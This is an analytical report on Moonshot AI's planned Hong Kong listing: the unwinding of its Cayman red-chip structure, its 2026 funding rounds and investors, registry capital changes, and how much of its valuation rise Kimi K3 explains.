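The rules did not ban red-chip listings, but in early 2026 the CSRC began to discourage them. Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) reported on 17 March that the CSRC had asked some companies to restructure before going ahead. A day later, Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026) reported that one motive was to oversee more closely how these companies use the money they raise. The CSRC then confirmed that it had told some companies to unwind their red-chip structures, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Particle News also described an industry memo aimed at "new red chips" that operate mainly in mainland China, a description that fits Moonshot.

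Companies could still argue for keeping an offshore structure, but they needed strong commercial reasons beyond easier financing, lawyers said in *Chinese companies rush to dismantle 'red-chip' structures*, an article in FT中文网, the Financial Times' Chinese edition. One of the lawyers estimated that regulators had asked 70 to 80 percent of companies applying to list overseas to unwind such structures.

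That is one person's guess, but the CSRC's clearances for Hong Kong listings support it. The table's counts for 2024 and 2025 are Han Kun's, as given in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*. The counts for early 2026 come from *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (王, 张 and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Direct listings cleared | Indirect listings cleared | Indirect share |
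|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 31 | 45% |
| 2025 | 102 | 29 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 86 | 2 | 2% |

Direct listings also cleared faster in the first half of 2026, with a median wait of 187 days. The only indirect Hong Kong listing with public dates took 344 days, but one case is weak evidence.

The Next Web attributes Moonshot's decision to revised listing rules, but the March reports describe officials applying the 2023 rules more strictly. A new regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and 王 and colleagues expect it to give the CSRC firmer legal grounds for questioning how a company built its offshore structure. Moonshot had already decided by then, so the regulation can only have made the decision harder to reverse.

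Moonshot was reluctant to give up its Cayman structure. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot might replace the Cayman company with one in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to the headline in Ben's Bites' *Moonshot AI may scrap its Cayman structure*. Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026) reported on 13 April that StepFun, a rival, had decided to restructure and Moonshot had not. Moonshot first asked for a waiver, according to The Next Web. An email to shareholders, which Bloomberg reported on 19 May, ended the uncertainty.

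### Moving the shareholders

On 13 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot would shut the Cayman company. As 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) summarized the report, Moonshot would buy back the early investors' shares, and the investors would put the money into the mainland company. Sacra describes the reported plan more simply, as a transfer of investors' stakes to the main Chinese company.

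The cash needed for the buyback depends on its price. Suppose a fund paid $30 million for shares that now amount to 1 percent of the company. At a valuation of $50 billion, they are worth $500 million. If funds like this one hold half the company, buying them all out at once at that valuation would take $25 billion, far more than Moonshot has ever raised. The company could instead pay the fund its original $30 million, provided the Beijing company sells the fund a 1 percent stake for the same amount. It could also buy investors out in turn, using the money each one reinvests to pay for the next buyback. Moonshot's actual terms are not public.

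Either way, the fund gives up its old shares before it has the new ones, unless the contracts make the two steps conditional on each other. 钛媒体 lists tax as another difficulty. A tax office may treat the buyback as a sale at today's value even when the fund gets back only its original investment, which would leave the fund with a large tax bill and no cash to pay it.

The restructuring does not require foreign investors to leave. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported in May, citing Bloomberg, that Moonshot planned a joint venture through which dollar funds could stay invested. According to 钛媒体's summary, investors might still be able to deal in dollars in November through an entity outside the mainland. These could be the same arrangement. None of the accounts explains how either would fit with the limits on foreign ownership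 that made VIEs popular.

Investors will probably have to wait longer to sell their shares than they would have under the old structure. For one year after a listing, Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling shares issued before the public offering. Shareholders also need clearance from the CSRC to convert their shares into H shares, which they must do before the shares can trade on the exchange. With a Cayman company, the waiting period is mostly set by contract and is often six months. If Moonshot lists in March 2027, second-round investors may have to hold their shares until March 2028.

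### The conversion on 29 July

On 29 July, Moonshot's mainland entity became a joint-stock company, the only type of Chinese company that can sell shares to the public. Li Yutong of National Business Daily found the change in the business registry the next day, so it is one of the few steps in Moonshot's preparations that can be confirmed without anonymous sources.

Yang Zhilin, previously a director, became chairman and replaced his co-founder Zhou Xinyu as manager. Zhou became a director, and Zhang Yutong, the president, also joined the board. The company registered Song Sijia as head of finance, a post that any company preparing a prospectus needs to fill.

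The conversion also freed Moonshot from the 50-shareholder cap. The cap therefore cannot explain why only large institutions could go on the shareholder register in the second round, unless Moonshot set that condition before it converted.

After the conversion, the registry still described the company as invested in or controlled by natural persons. The label for companies with foreign shareholders normally mentions foreign investment, so the dollar funds had probably not become direct shareholders by the end of July. Consistent with this, DoNews' *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post report from 10 September, said the unwinding was still unfinished.

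### Why the restructuring set the pace of the rounds

Investors who bought into Moonshot in the summer of 2026 needed to know which company's shares they were getting. Shares in the Cayman company would need replacing within months, and the Beijing company was not yet ready to take every kind of investor. Moonshot still raised money during the changeover, but each contract had to provide for the move to the Beijing company. The first round's closing became public on the same day as the conversion, and the second round was under way by then.

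The restructuring also made it easier to bring in mainland investors. According to DoNews' *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that Moonshot was bringing in several important state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval for the listing. The listing application has to name the shareholders, so a round meant partly to choose them has to come first.

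Under its long-standing guidance, the Hong Kong exchange also requires late investors to have paid at least 28 clear days before the company first applies to list, or at least 180 clear days before its shares start trading. This prevents people from buying cheaply just before the public does. The second round opened barely four weeks before Moonshot's reported application in early September, so the 180-day limit would apply. Trading could begin in late February 2027 at the earliest if the last investors paid on 27 August, the date Moonshot had given them, or in early April if they paid on 6 October.

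To list in the first quarter of 2027, its reported target, Moonshot would have to close the round by the end of September unless the exchange made an exception. The guidance also explains why Moonshot would set a firm payment date despite plenty of demand, since every week of delay could push back the listing.

### From the July notice to the September filing

In July, Moonshot sent investors a resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) put the earliest date within half a year, or about January 2027. It reported that Moonshot had been preparing before Kimi K3 came out and thought the time was right once ARR reached $300 million in June. K3 was therefore not the reason for the listing, though it may have made it easier to sell.

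At the start of August, a report circulated that Moonshot could apply for a Hong Kong listing that month. A person familiar with the matter called it untrue, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), but a headline in Hong Kong Commercial Daily attributed the denial to Moonshot itself. The denial covered only the August date. Five days later, DoNews relayed a report that Moonshot would apply by 30 September and list at the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027. Two Financial Times sources expected the listing in 2027, and a third thought it could come sooner if Moonshot settled its regulatory problems.

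The Chinese outlet LatePost reported on Wednesday, 2 September, that Moonshot had applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) added that Moonshot had submitted the application form, known as an A1, that week. The week began on 31 August, so the report that the insider had denied was wrong by at most three days.

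Moonshot would not confirm the application. It told a reporter that it did not comment on market rumors and had nothing to disclose, according to an account carried by 金融界. A confidential application keeps the draft prospectus private, normally until after the exchange's listing committee has considered it. Until then, outsiders cannot see audited revenue, the list of shareholders or the prices they paid.

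Moonshot applied before it had finished dismantling the old structure. China Money Network wrote that the move onshore was a condition for the application, but this cannot mean that every step had to be complete. Moonshot probably needed only to have converted the Beijing company before applying, and could deal with the Cayman company while regulators reviewed the application.

### Five billion dollars

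China Money Network reported on 3 September that Moonshot wanted to raise $3 billion in its Hong Kong listing. On 4 September, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) gave a figure of up to $5 billion, as did Constantin's *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026). The figures don't necessarily conflict, because "up to $5 billion" includes $3 billion. 金融界 expected the listing in 2026, but in October Bloomberg's sources said it was planned for the first quarter of 2027. They still put the maximum at $5 billion.

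At a valuation of $50 billion before the new money, Moonshot would have to sell 9.1 percent of the company to raise $5 billion, or 5.7 percent to raise $3 billion. Either sale would be large for Hong Kong. The biggest listing there by a mainland company in the first half of 2026 raised HK$20.1 billion, or about $2.6 billion, according to 王 and colleagues. All 118 new listings in the first nine months of the year together raised HK$388 billion, according to 金融界, so a $5 billion sale would equal about a tenth of that.

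The October report, as relayed by 金融界, lists Bank of America as the overall coordinator and China International Capital Corporation (CICC), Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as the sponsors. The coordinator runs the sale and advises on the price and on who gets shares. The sponsors examine the company and are accountable to the exchange for what they find. Moonshot could begin sounding out investors in October, according to Hong Kong Commercial Daily.

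The South China Morning Post reported on 10 September that Moonshot might also list on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, Ruberry (2026) attributed the idea to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong exchange had 879 applications to handle in the first nine months of 2026, including 378 left over from 2025. Unwinding the offshore structure would also make it easier to list in Shanghai, because mainland exchanges set higher size thresholds for red-chip companies, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes.

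Within hours, someone familiar with the matter denied the Shanghai plan in comments to STAR Market Daily. DoNews' *月之暗面否认两地上市传闻* (2026), a machine-written item that reports the denial, adds that Moonshot is not preparing to go public at all, which the shareholder resolution and the conversion contradict. The denial itself may be accurate, since one of the South China Morning Post's two sources described only an intention to list in Shanghai some time after Hong Kong.

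### What could delay it

A company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying to list abroad. If the regulator accepted Moonshot's filing on 2 September and took the median 187 days, clearance would come around 8 March 2027, leaving about three weeks to sell the shares and list before the quarter ends on 31 March. If it took the average of 211 days, clearance would come on 1 April, a day after the quarter ends. State-backed shareholders or the company's prominence might speed up the review, but prominence could also slow it down.

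Other agencies can also slow the listing. According to FT中文网, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has become involved in approving overseas listings. It also reviewed Meta's deal for Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

Moonshot may also be under investigation over data security. Hong Kong Commercial Daily wrote on 6 October that, according to earlier reports, regulators had opened such investigations into both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that the effect on the listing was unclear. Kitson had described them in similar terms. Neither account names the agencies, the data in question or the date the investigations began, and both may rely on the same earlier report. If the investigations exist, they could block the listing, because the overseas-listing rules forbid any listing that the authorities consider a danger to national security. The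 CSRC probably would not clear Moonshot while another agency was still deciding that question.

Yang and Zhang Yutao, the chief technology officer, are also in a legal dispute with Recurrent.ai, a software developer that owns shares in Moonshot. Recurrent.ai and some of its investors have accused them of wrongdoing and demanded compensation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) reported on 12 October that the two sides were in talks to settle before the listing. If they do not settle, Moonshot might have to describe the claim in its prospectus.

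China asked banks to pause listings because share prices were falling, according to a 12 November headline in China Law & Practice's *Foreign Direct Investment* (2026), which does not specify whether the request covers Hong Kong. The Wall Street Journal reported the Cayman buyback on 13 November, so Moonshot was apparently still preparing to list.

On 26 November, the same publication reported that red-chip companies incorporated after 2023 could no longer list overseas. Yang founded Moonshot in April 2023, so the cutoff may not have applied to Moonshot even if it had kept its Cayman company. But by then, a company that had spent the year arguing for a waiver would have had very little chance of getting one.

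## Who invested

Nobody has published a full list of investors for either July round. Reports on the first round's closing, including those by Li Yutong and by Nie Yinghao of 证券时报, name no buyers. The press has named the main backers of earlier rounds, and China's business registry shows some of the shareholders as of July. Neither source proves that these investors bought in July, because they may have bought their shares months or years earlier.

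### Backers of the earlier rounds

金融界 gives the history round by round. The last column of the table shows the money raised divided by the reported valuation, assuming the valuation includes the new money.

| Date | Named investors | Money raised | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), ZhenFund | over $200 million | over 67% |
| February 2024 | Alibaba (lead) | over $1 billion | over 40% |
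| May 2024 | Tencent, Gaorong Ventures | not given | – |
| December 2025 | none named | $500 million | 11.6% |
| February 2026 | none named | over $700 million | about 7% |
| May 2026 | Meituan's Long-Z fund (lead), China Mobile, Shuimu Capital | about $2 billion | about 10% |

Either the sum or the valuation given for June 2023 is probably wrong, because founders rarely sell two thirds of a company within two months of starting it.

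Alibaba led the round in which investors bought over 40 percent of Moonshot. A lead investor usually takes the largest share, so Alibaba may well be the biggest outside shareholder. If the investors in that round bought nothing more, later rounds would have diluted their combined stake from 40 percent to about 27 percent by the end of July 2026, or somewhat less counting the May 2024 round.

The list is incomplete. China Times, a Chinese business newspaper, also names the social media company Xiaohongshu and the games company 37 Interactive as investors, but does not say when they invested.

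金融界's list also omits Monolith Management, which invested early and bought more shares several times, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story. Cao Xi, a former partner at Sequoia China, founded the firm with Tim Wang, a former partner at Boyu Capital. Cao runs its venture investments, and Wang runs its strategy for listed shares. Monolith raised $289 million in 2025. In early August 2026, a week after Moonshot's valuation reached $35 billion, Monolith was planning to raise another fund of about $500 million for Chinese AI companies and close it by the end of the year.

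Monolith's early stake in Moonshot helps it attract money for a new fund, and every rise in Moonshot's valuation makes that stake look better. But even if the new fund spent all $500 million on Moonshot, it would get only 1.4 percent of the company at the first round's price, or about 1 percent at the second's.

### The new shareholders of July

On 9 July, the technology site Bianews reported that several funds had joined the Beijing company's registered shareholders. It named two: a Shanghai fund linked to the national social security fund, and Shenzhen Hexie Growth III. The company's registered capital had risen from 1 million yuan to about 1.524 million.

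Registered capital is the nominal sum that shareholders agree to contribute, and each shareholder's portion normally determines their stake. In a funding round, a tiny part of the money counts as registered capital and the rest goes into the company's reserves. Investors who buy 10 percent of a company with 1 million yuan of registered capital add about 111,000 yuan to that capital, whether they pay $2 million or $2 billion.

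Moonshot added 524,000 yuan, 34 percent of the new total. That is over three times the share it sold in either the May round or the first July round. At the first July round's pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, investors would have paid $16.5 billion for 34 percent, and nobody has reported a raise of that size.

Investors from several earlier rounds probably account for most of the increase. Moonshot was dismantling its offshore structure at the time, and these investors would have needed shares in the Beijing company to replace their shares in the Cayman one. Some of the new capital may belong to buyers in the May round, and some could be shares for employees. All of this is inference, because the registry does not record why a shareholder joined.

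Hexie Growth III's stake also suggests earlier purchases. China Times put it at 11.76 percent on 24 July. All the buyers in the first round together got 10 percent, so the fund cannot have bought its whole stake there. Nor can it have bought the whole stake in the May round, which raised roughly $2 billion, because 11.76 percent would have cost $2.35 billion. The fund may have bought shares in the December 2025 or February 2026 round, for which 金融界 names no investors.

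Both new shareholders include state money, but a private investment firm, IDG Capital, probably manages them. According to China Times, the National Council for Social Security Fund, which runs China's national pension reserve, supplied 29.37 percent of Hexie Growth III's capital, and a Shenzhen city fund supplied 22.03 percent. "Hexie" means harmony, and Private Equity International's *IDG receives RMB1.2bn from NSSF* reported that the same pension reserve was backing IDG's Harmony Growth Fund, so Hexie Growth III is probably a later fund in that series. A Reuters story on Zawya described a 5.1 billion yuan fund that IDG also manages, which is probably the Shanghai fund, whose full name mentions technology in the Yangtze River Delta.

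The pension reserve's share of Hexie Growth III corresponds to 3.5 percent of Moonshot, worth about $1.1 billion at the first round's valuation. The Shenzhen fund's share corresponds to 2.6 percent.

### Three more capital increases

These entries predate the first round's closing, so they don't show who invested in it. Moonshot later raised its registered capital three more times, according to 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026), 证券时报's *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元 增幅达417.09%* and 财经网's *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026).

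| Reported | Capital before (yuan) | Capital after (yuan) | Added capital as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 1 million | 1.524 million | 34% |
| 14 August | 1.52 million | 2.24 million | 32% |
| 24 September | 2.24 million | 11.58 million | 81% |
| 10 October | 11.58 million | 14.37 million | 19% |

The August increase probably includes the first round's buyers, but they cannot account for all of it, because a 10 percent stake would have added only about 169,000 of the roughly 715,000 yuan. More of the earlier investors may have moved onshore at the same time.

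October's increase appeared four days after Bloomberg reported that the second round was complete. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the increase would correspond to $12.1 billion of new money, about twice the estimate for the second round.

In September, Moonshot probably turned part of its reserves into share capital, which gives every holder more shares and leaves the stakes unchanged. If new investors had received all the capital added that month, they would own 81 percent of the company. Companies often convert reserves in this way before a listing to lower the price of each share. If Moonshot's shares have the usual nominal value of 1 yuan, 2.24 million of them would cost about $22,000 each at a valuation of $50 billion. With 14.37 million shares, the price is still about $3,500, so Moonshot will probably have to increase the number of shares again before selling any to the public.

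The public registry is unlikely to show who received the new shares. For a joint-stock company, it lists the founding shareholders, meaning those who held shares when the company converted to that form. Moonshot converted on 29 July, so the notices from September and October list the same three people and entities as holders, Yang Zhilin, Hexie Growth III and Zhou Xinyu. The first round's buyers had probably not received their shares by the conversion, because registered capital was still about 1.52 million yuan just before the August increase.

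### One name for the first round

One report, 战投观察's 22 October survey of state funds, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), names the National AI Industry Investment Fund as the lead investor in Moonshot's F round. Two days earlier, 界面's *新石器完成近4亿美元融资，国家人工智能产业投资基金领投* (2026) listed Moonshot among the fund's investments but did not specify the round.

The fund has 60 billion yuan, about $8.9 billion, and may invest only in AI. Almost all its money comes from the third phase of the "Big Fund", China's state investment fund for the chip industry. The AI fund has never published its holdings. On 19 October, an official at the industry ministry said the AI fund had backed a number of good projects, but did not name them. 战投观察 compiled its list from the business registry and press reports, and does not explain where the claim about Moonshot comes from.

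The survey's entry for DeepSeek is at least consistent with other reports. According to the survey, the fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28 percent of the company, which implies a valuation of about $52 billion, close to the one reported for DeepSeek's June round. The survey doesn't give the fund's stake in Moonshot or the sum it paid.

An investor can lead a round without providing most of the money. The fund put 1.4 billion yuan, about $207 million, into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese company Kuaishou. The same amount would have covered 6 percent of Moonshot's first round and bought 0.6 percent of the company.

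No investor in the second round has been publicly named. The Financial Times reported in August that Moonshot was bringing in several state-backed investors, and the national AI fund could be one of them. The fund may therefore have invested in the second round, either in addition to the first or instead of it.

According to 金融界's figures, Moonshot raised at least $4.4 billion before July. The first July round added $3.5 billion and the second perhaps $5.6 billion, so together they may account for as much as two thirds of all the money the company has raised. The national fund is the only investor in the July rounds that has been publicly identified.

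### What each kind of investor gains

Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all develop their own AI models, so a stake in Moonshot protects them if its models turn out better. They may also gain business from it. Alibaba, for example, supplies Moonshot with computing power and can earn back some of its investment.

China Mobile may want Moonshot as a supplier. 战投观察 describes a 26 billion yuan fund through which China Mobile invests in companies whose technology it can use. Arclight Quantum (弧光量子) already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and the two began joint research after the fund invested. If China Mobile takes the same approach with Moonshot, Moonshot will gain a large customer as well as the money. It is unclear whether China Mobile's investment in Moonshot came from this fund.

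Funds that raise their money in dollars must eventually sell their shares to repay their own investors. The recovery of Hong Kong's market for new listings since 2025 has made that easier, and 凤凰网 links it to a revival in fundraising by dollar funds that invest in China. But since January 2025, American rules have barred US investors from most new private investments in Chinese developers of the largest AI models, which leaves more room for Chinese money.

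State funds have different aims. The pension reserve needs a return to help pay for future pensions. City funds such as Shenzhen's often try to attract companies and jobs, though nobody has reported such a condition for Moonshot. The national AI fund aims to build up the industry, and because its 13-year life runs until 2038, it doesn't have to sell soon after a listing. Another state fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, led a round for the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list.

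Late buyers hope to sell much sooner. A partner at an investment firm, whom Nie calls Fang Chao, said that revenue and profit could not support the $35 billion valuation. Fang saw the price as a bet that Moonshot would become one of the few Chinese AI companies that could sustain themselves and compete internationally, and said that someone who judged AI companies like traditional businesses might never invest in one. A late buyer can profit before the outcome of that bet is known if the shares list at a higher price and stay there until the one-year ban on selling ends.

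### What state money changes

State investors may improve the listing's chances of approval, as Moonshot reportedly hoped in August. Other investors could then take a national fund's investment as a sign of government support, and pay more or ask for less protection. But the agencies reviewing the listing are separate from the funds and can still object.

A state shareholder could help or hurt Moonshot's sales. It may reassure government bodies and state-owned companies in China that Moonshot is a safe supplier. It may also put off foreign customers who worry about Beijing's access to their data, and a growing part of Moonshot's revenue comes from abroad. Customers who run Kimi's open-weight models on their own hardware have less reason to worry, but Moonshot earns less from them.

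State investment has not visibly changed who controls Moonshot. The pension reserve and the Shenzhen fund together hold about 6 percent of the company through Hexie Growth III, whose manager normally casts the votes. The government has more influence over Moonshot through its power to decide whether the company can list than through voting its shares.

A small stake can still matter if it comes with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. No report mentions such a right at Moonshot. The board changes that Li Yutong found in the registry on 30 July involved only the company's own executives, though a fund that joined in either July round could have gained a seat since then.

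## How fast the valuation rose and what Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025 to $50 billion in the second round, less than ten months later. Most of the increase came before Moonshot released Kimi K3, although many reports credit the model with it. Some of the increase was cash that investors had paid in.

### The rounds since December

TechNode (2025) reported on 31 December that Moonshot had raised $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation, which 腾讯财经 later described as post-money. IDG Capital, which probably manages Hexie Growth III, led the round with $150 million.

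Less than three weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Moonshot was about to close another round at a $4.8 billion valuation. No later account mentions that valuation. It equals the December valuation of $4.3 billion plus the $500 million raised that month, so it may count that money twice, although CNBC's sources described a new round.

Two reports from 17 February differ on whether Moonshot had already reached a $10 billion valuation. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Startup Moonshot Targets $10 Billion Valuation* (2026) described it as the target of talks that had begun in late January. CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) put the valuation past $10 billion, with more than $700 million raised. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* reported that by mid-March Moonshot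 had reached $10 billion and was seeking up to $1 billion more at about $18 billion.

Meituan then led a round that valued Moonshot at $20 billion post-money, as CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 6 May. The first July round valued the company at $31.5 billion pre-money, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资* (2026).

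| Round | Money raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $3.8 billion (calculated) | $4.3 billion | TechNode, 腾讯财经 |
| February 2026 | over $700 million | $9.3 billion (calculated) | $10 billion | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | $18 billion (calculated) | $20 billion | Bloomberg, CnTechPost |
| First round, June to July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $35 billion | 东方财富网, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* |
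| Second round, July to October 2026 | unknown | $50 billion | unknown | KrASIA, 金融界 |

The February figures assume that the $10 billion included the new money, which Bloomberg did not specify.

Several Chinese histories of Moonshot's funding include an $18 billion valuation, which fits the May round better than any earlier one. The May valuation of $20 billion, less the $2 billion raised, is $18 billion. 凤凰网 also wrote on 5 August that Moonshot had gone from $18 billion to $50 billion in about three months, which points to early May. IT之家's *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资，有望最快6个月内赴港上市* (2026) instead dates the rise from $10 billion to $18 billion to three rounds in January and February, but Moonshot was still seeking money at $18 billion in mid-March.

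Reports differ on how much Moonshot raised in the winter. IT之家 lists $500 million, $700 million and another $700 million. 节点AI (2026), in *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资*, lists $500 million in both December and January, then $700 million in both February and March. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 Kimi 估值涨至 315 亿美元*, Moonshot had raised about $3.9 billion in six months, a total reported in May. IT之家's three amounts plus the $2 billion from May equal $3.9 billion, so 节点AI probably counted December's money twice.

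The table omits the second $700 million because nobody has reported the valuation at which it was raised. It could have been the $10 billion to $12 billion that CnTechPost mentioned in February, or March's $18 billion.

With these corrections, Moonshot probably completed five rounds in 2026. 红星资本局 counted six, but it listed the first July round twice, and it seems to have included December's $500 million and left out the second July round. Bloomberg called the June raise the third in six months, so it must have counted the winter's payments as one round. Both ways of counting are defensible because Moonshot had raised money on a rolling basis since mid-2025, taking instalments at rising prices (Cheng, *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks*).

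### The price of a share and the new money

The pre-money valuation rose 59 percent between the two July rounds, from $31.5 billion to $50 billion. But $3.5 billion of that $18.5 billion increase was cash that first-round investors had just paid in. The step-up from the first round's post-money valuation of $35 billion was 43 percent.

Multiplying the step-ups of successive rounds gives the rise in the price per share since December.

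| Round | Calculation | Step-up | Rise since December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $9.3bn ÷ $4.3bn | 2.16 | 2.2 times |
| May 2026 | $18bn ÷ $10bn | 1.80 | 3.9 times |
| First round | $31.5bn ÷ $20bn | 1.58 | 6.1 times |
| Second round | $50bn ÷ $35bn | 1.43 | 8.8 times |

The headline valuation rose 11.6-fold over the same period, from $4.3 billion to $50 billion. IDG's return was lower because of dilution. In December it paid $150 million for about 3.5 percent of the company, and the next three rounds reduced that stake to 2.6 percent. At the second round's price, the stake was worth $1.3 billion, or 8.8 times what IDG paid. Without dilution, it would have been worth 11.6 times what IDG paid.

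The headline valuation rose by $45.7 billion. Investors paid in $6.2 billion of that in the February, May and first July rounds. Higher share prices added $24.5 billion in those three rounds and $15 billion in the second July round.

The 8.8 depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Rise in price per share |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 times |
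| The $10 billion in February excluded the new money | 8.8 times |
| Moonshot sold a further $700 million of shares in March at $18 billion post-money | 8.4 times |
| Moonshot gave employees new shares equal to 5 percent of the total | 8.3 times |
| The $50 billion included $5 billion of new money | 7.9 times |
| The $4.3 billion in December excluded the new money | 7.8 times |

The case with employee shares is realistic because, according to CnTechPost, Moonshot planned in May to increase its stock options sharply to keep researchers from leaving. The 5 percent figure is only an example. If all four assumptions that lower the result were true, the price per share would still have risen about 6.5 times.

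腾讯财经 wrote on 29 July that the valuation had risen twelvefold in six months. That figure requires rounding up and using the $50 billion, which was only an asking price at the time. The $35 billion that investors had agreed to was 8.1 times the December valuation, so LatePost wrote "about eight times" in September.

### What investors saw in Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on the night of 16 July, Beijing time, though some accounts date it to the 17th. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it was the largest open-weight model in the world. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a very long document or a large codebase.

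Comparisons with rival models were more useful to investors. Within hours, K3 took first place in a coding ranking run by the testing site Arena, according to 澎湃新闻's *估值500亿美元！月之暗面计划8月启动上市前最后一轮融资* (2026). It was the first Chinese model to do so. Arena asks people to choose the better of two models' work without naming the models. K3 scored 1,679 points in front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to IT之家. It also led in six of the ranking's seven subcategories, KrASIA reported.

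On an index that tests a broader range of skills than front-end coding, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, a task cost half as much with K3 as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网.

Moonshot charged nearly four times as much for text generated by K3 as for text generated by its previous model, K2.6, which cost $4 per million tokens. Even so, within 48 hours customers' requests were using nearly all of Moonshot's server capacity. On the evening of 19 July, the company stopped selling new subscriptions to keep serving people who had already paid.

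The suspension was a sign of both strong demand and a shortage of computing power. LatePost points out that, unlike a traditional software company, a model company has high costs for each additional sale because every request uses computing power. K3 therefore gave Moonshot both a reason to raise more money and a chance to ask a higher price for its shares.

Moonshot released K3's parameters on 27 July. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud made their systems compatible with the model the same day, and Alibaba ran it on 64 of its own chips, according to 澎湃新闻. K3 could therefore run on Chinese hardware, which helps Moonshot because it has limited access to American chips.

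K3's debut set off a sell-off in technology stocks, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker quoted by 澎湃新闻, said the valuations of leading American model companies might come under pressure and investors might value Chinese ones more highly. It added that these changes would last only if commercial results followed.

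K3 also brought political risk. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips and of distillation, which means using the output of competitors' models to improve one's own. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot of distillation in February. Neither accusation visibly lowered Moonshot's valuation. The company sought $18 billion a month after Anthropic's accusation and was asking the full $50 billion by the time Bloomberg reported the White House official's.

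### K3 or the rush before the listing

Moonshot's valuation has risen four times since December, but only the last increase came after K3's release, because the company had set the first July round's $31.5 billion valuation in June. Bloomberg reported the valuation of up to $50 billion five days after the release.

凤凰网 nevertheless calls K3 the main reason for the jump from $18 billion to $50 billion. The price per share rose 2.25 times over that period, but it had already risen 1.58 times by June. 凤凰网 also links the jump to the release of the parameters on 27 July, six days after the $50 billion valuation became public.

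K3 added at most $15 billion, the entire last step-up, which is about a third of the increase in the headline valuation since December. Without that step-up, the price per share would still have risen 6.1 times.

The share price did not rise noticeably faster after K3 either. On 8 June, 33 days after the $20 billion valuation became public, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation, or 50 percent more per share. Bloomberg reported the $50 billion figure 43 days later, which was another 50 percent increase per share after allowing for the new shares sold in the first round.

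But the increase might have slowed without K3. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two rivals that had listed in Hong Kong in January, had already peaked, MiniMax's in March and Zhipu's on 22 June. If their share prices had encouraged investors to pay more for Moonshot, this effect was probably weakening by July. K3 is then the obvious candidate for what kept Moonshot's valuation rising.

Investors may also have been betting partly on K3 before it existed. According to TechNode, Yang Zhilin said in December that the new money would buy computing power to speed up K3's training, with the aim of matching the world's best models in 2026.

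Suppose an investor thought in June that Moonshot would be worth $50 billion if K3 succeeded and $20 billion if it disappointed, and considered both equally likely. A fair price would have been $35 billion. K3's success would then have raised the fair price to $50 billion, an increase of 43 percent. The numbers are chosen to fit, but they illustrate how K3 could have contributed to the price both before and after its release.

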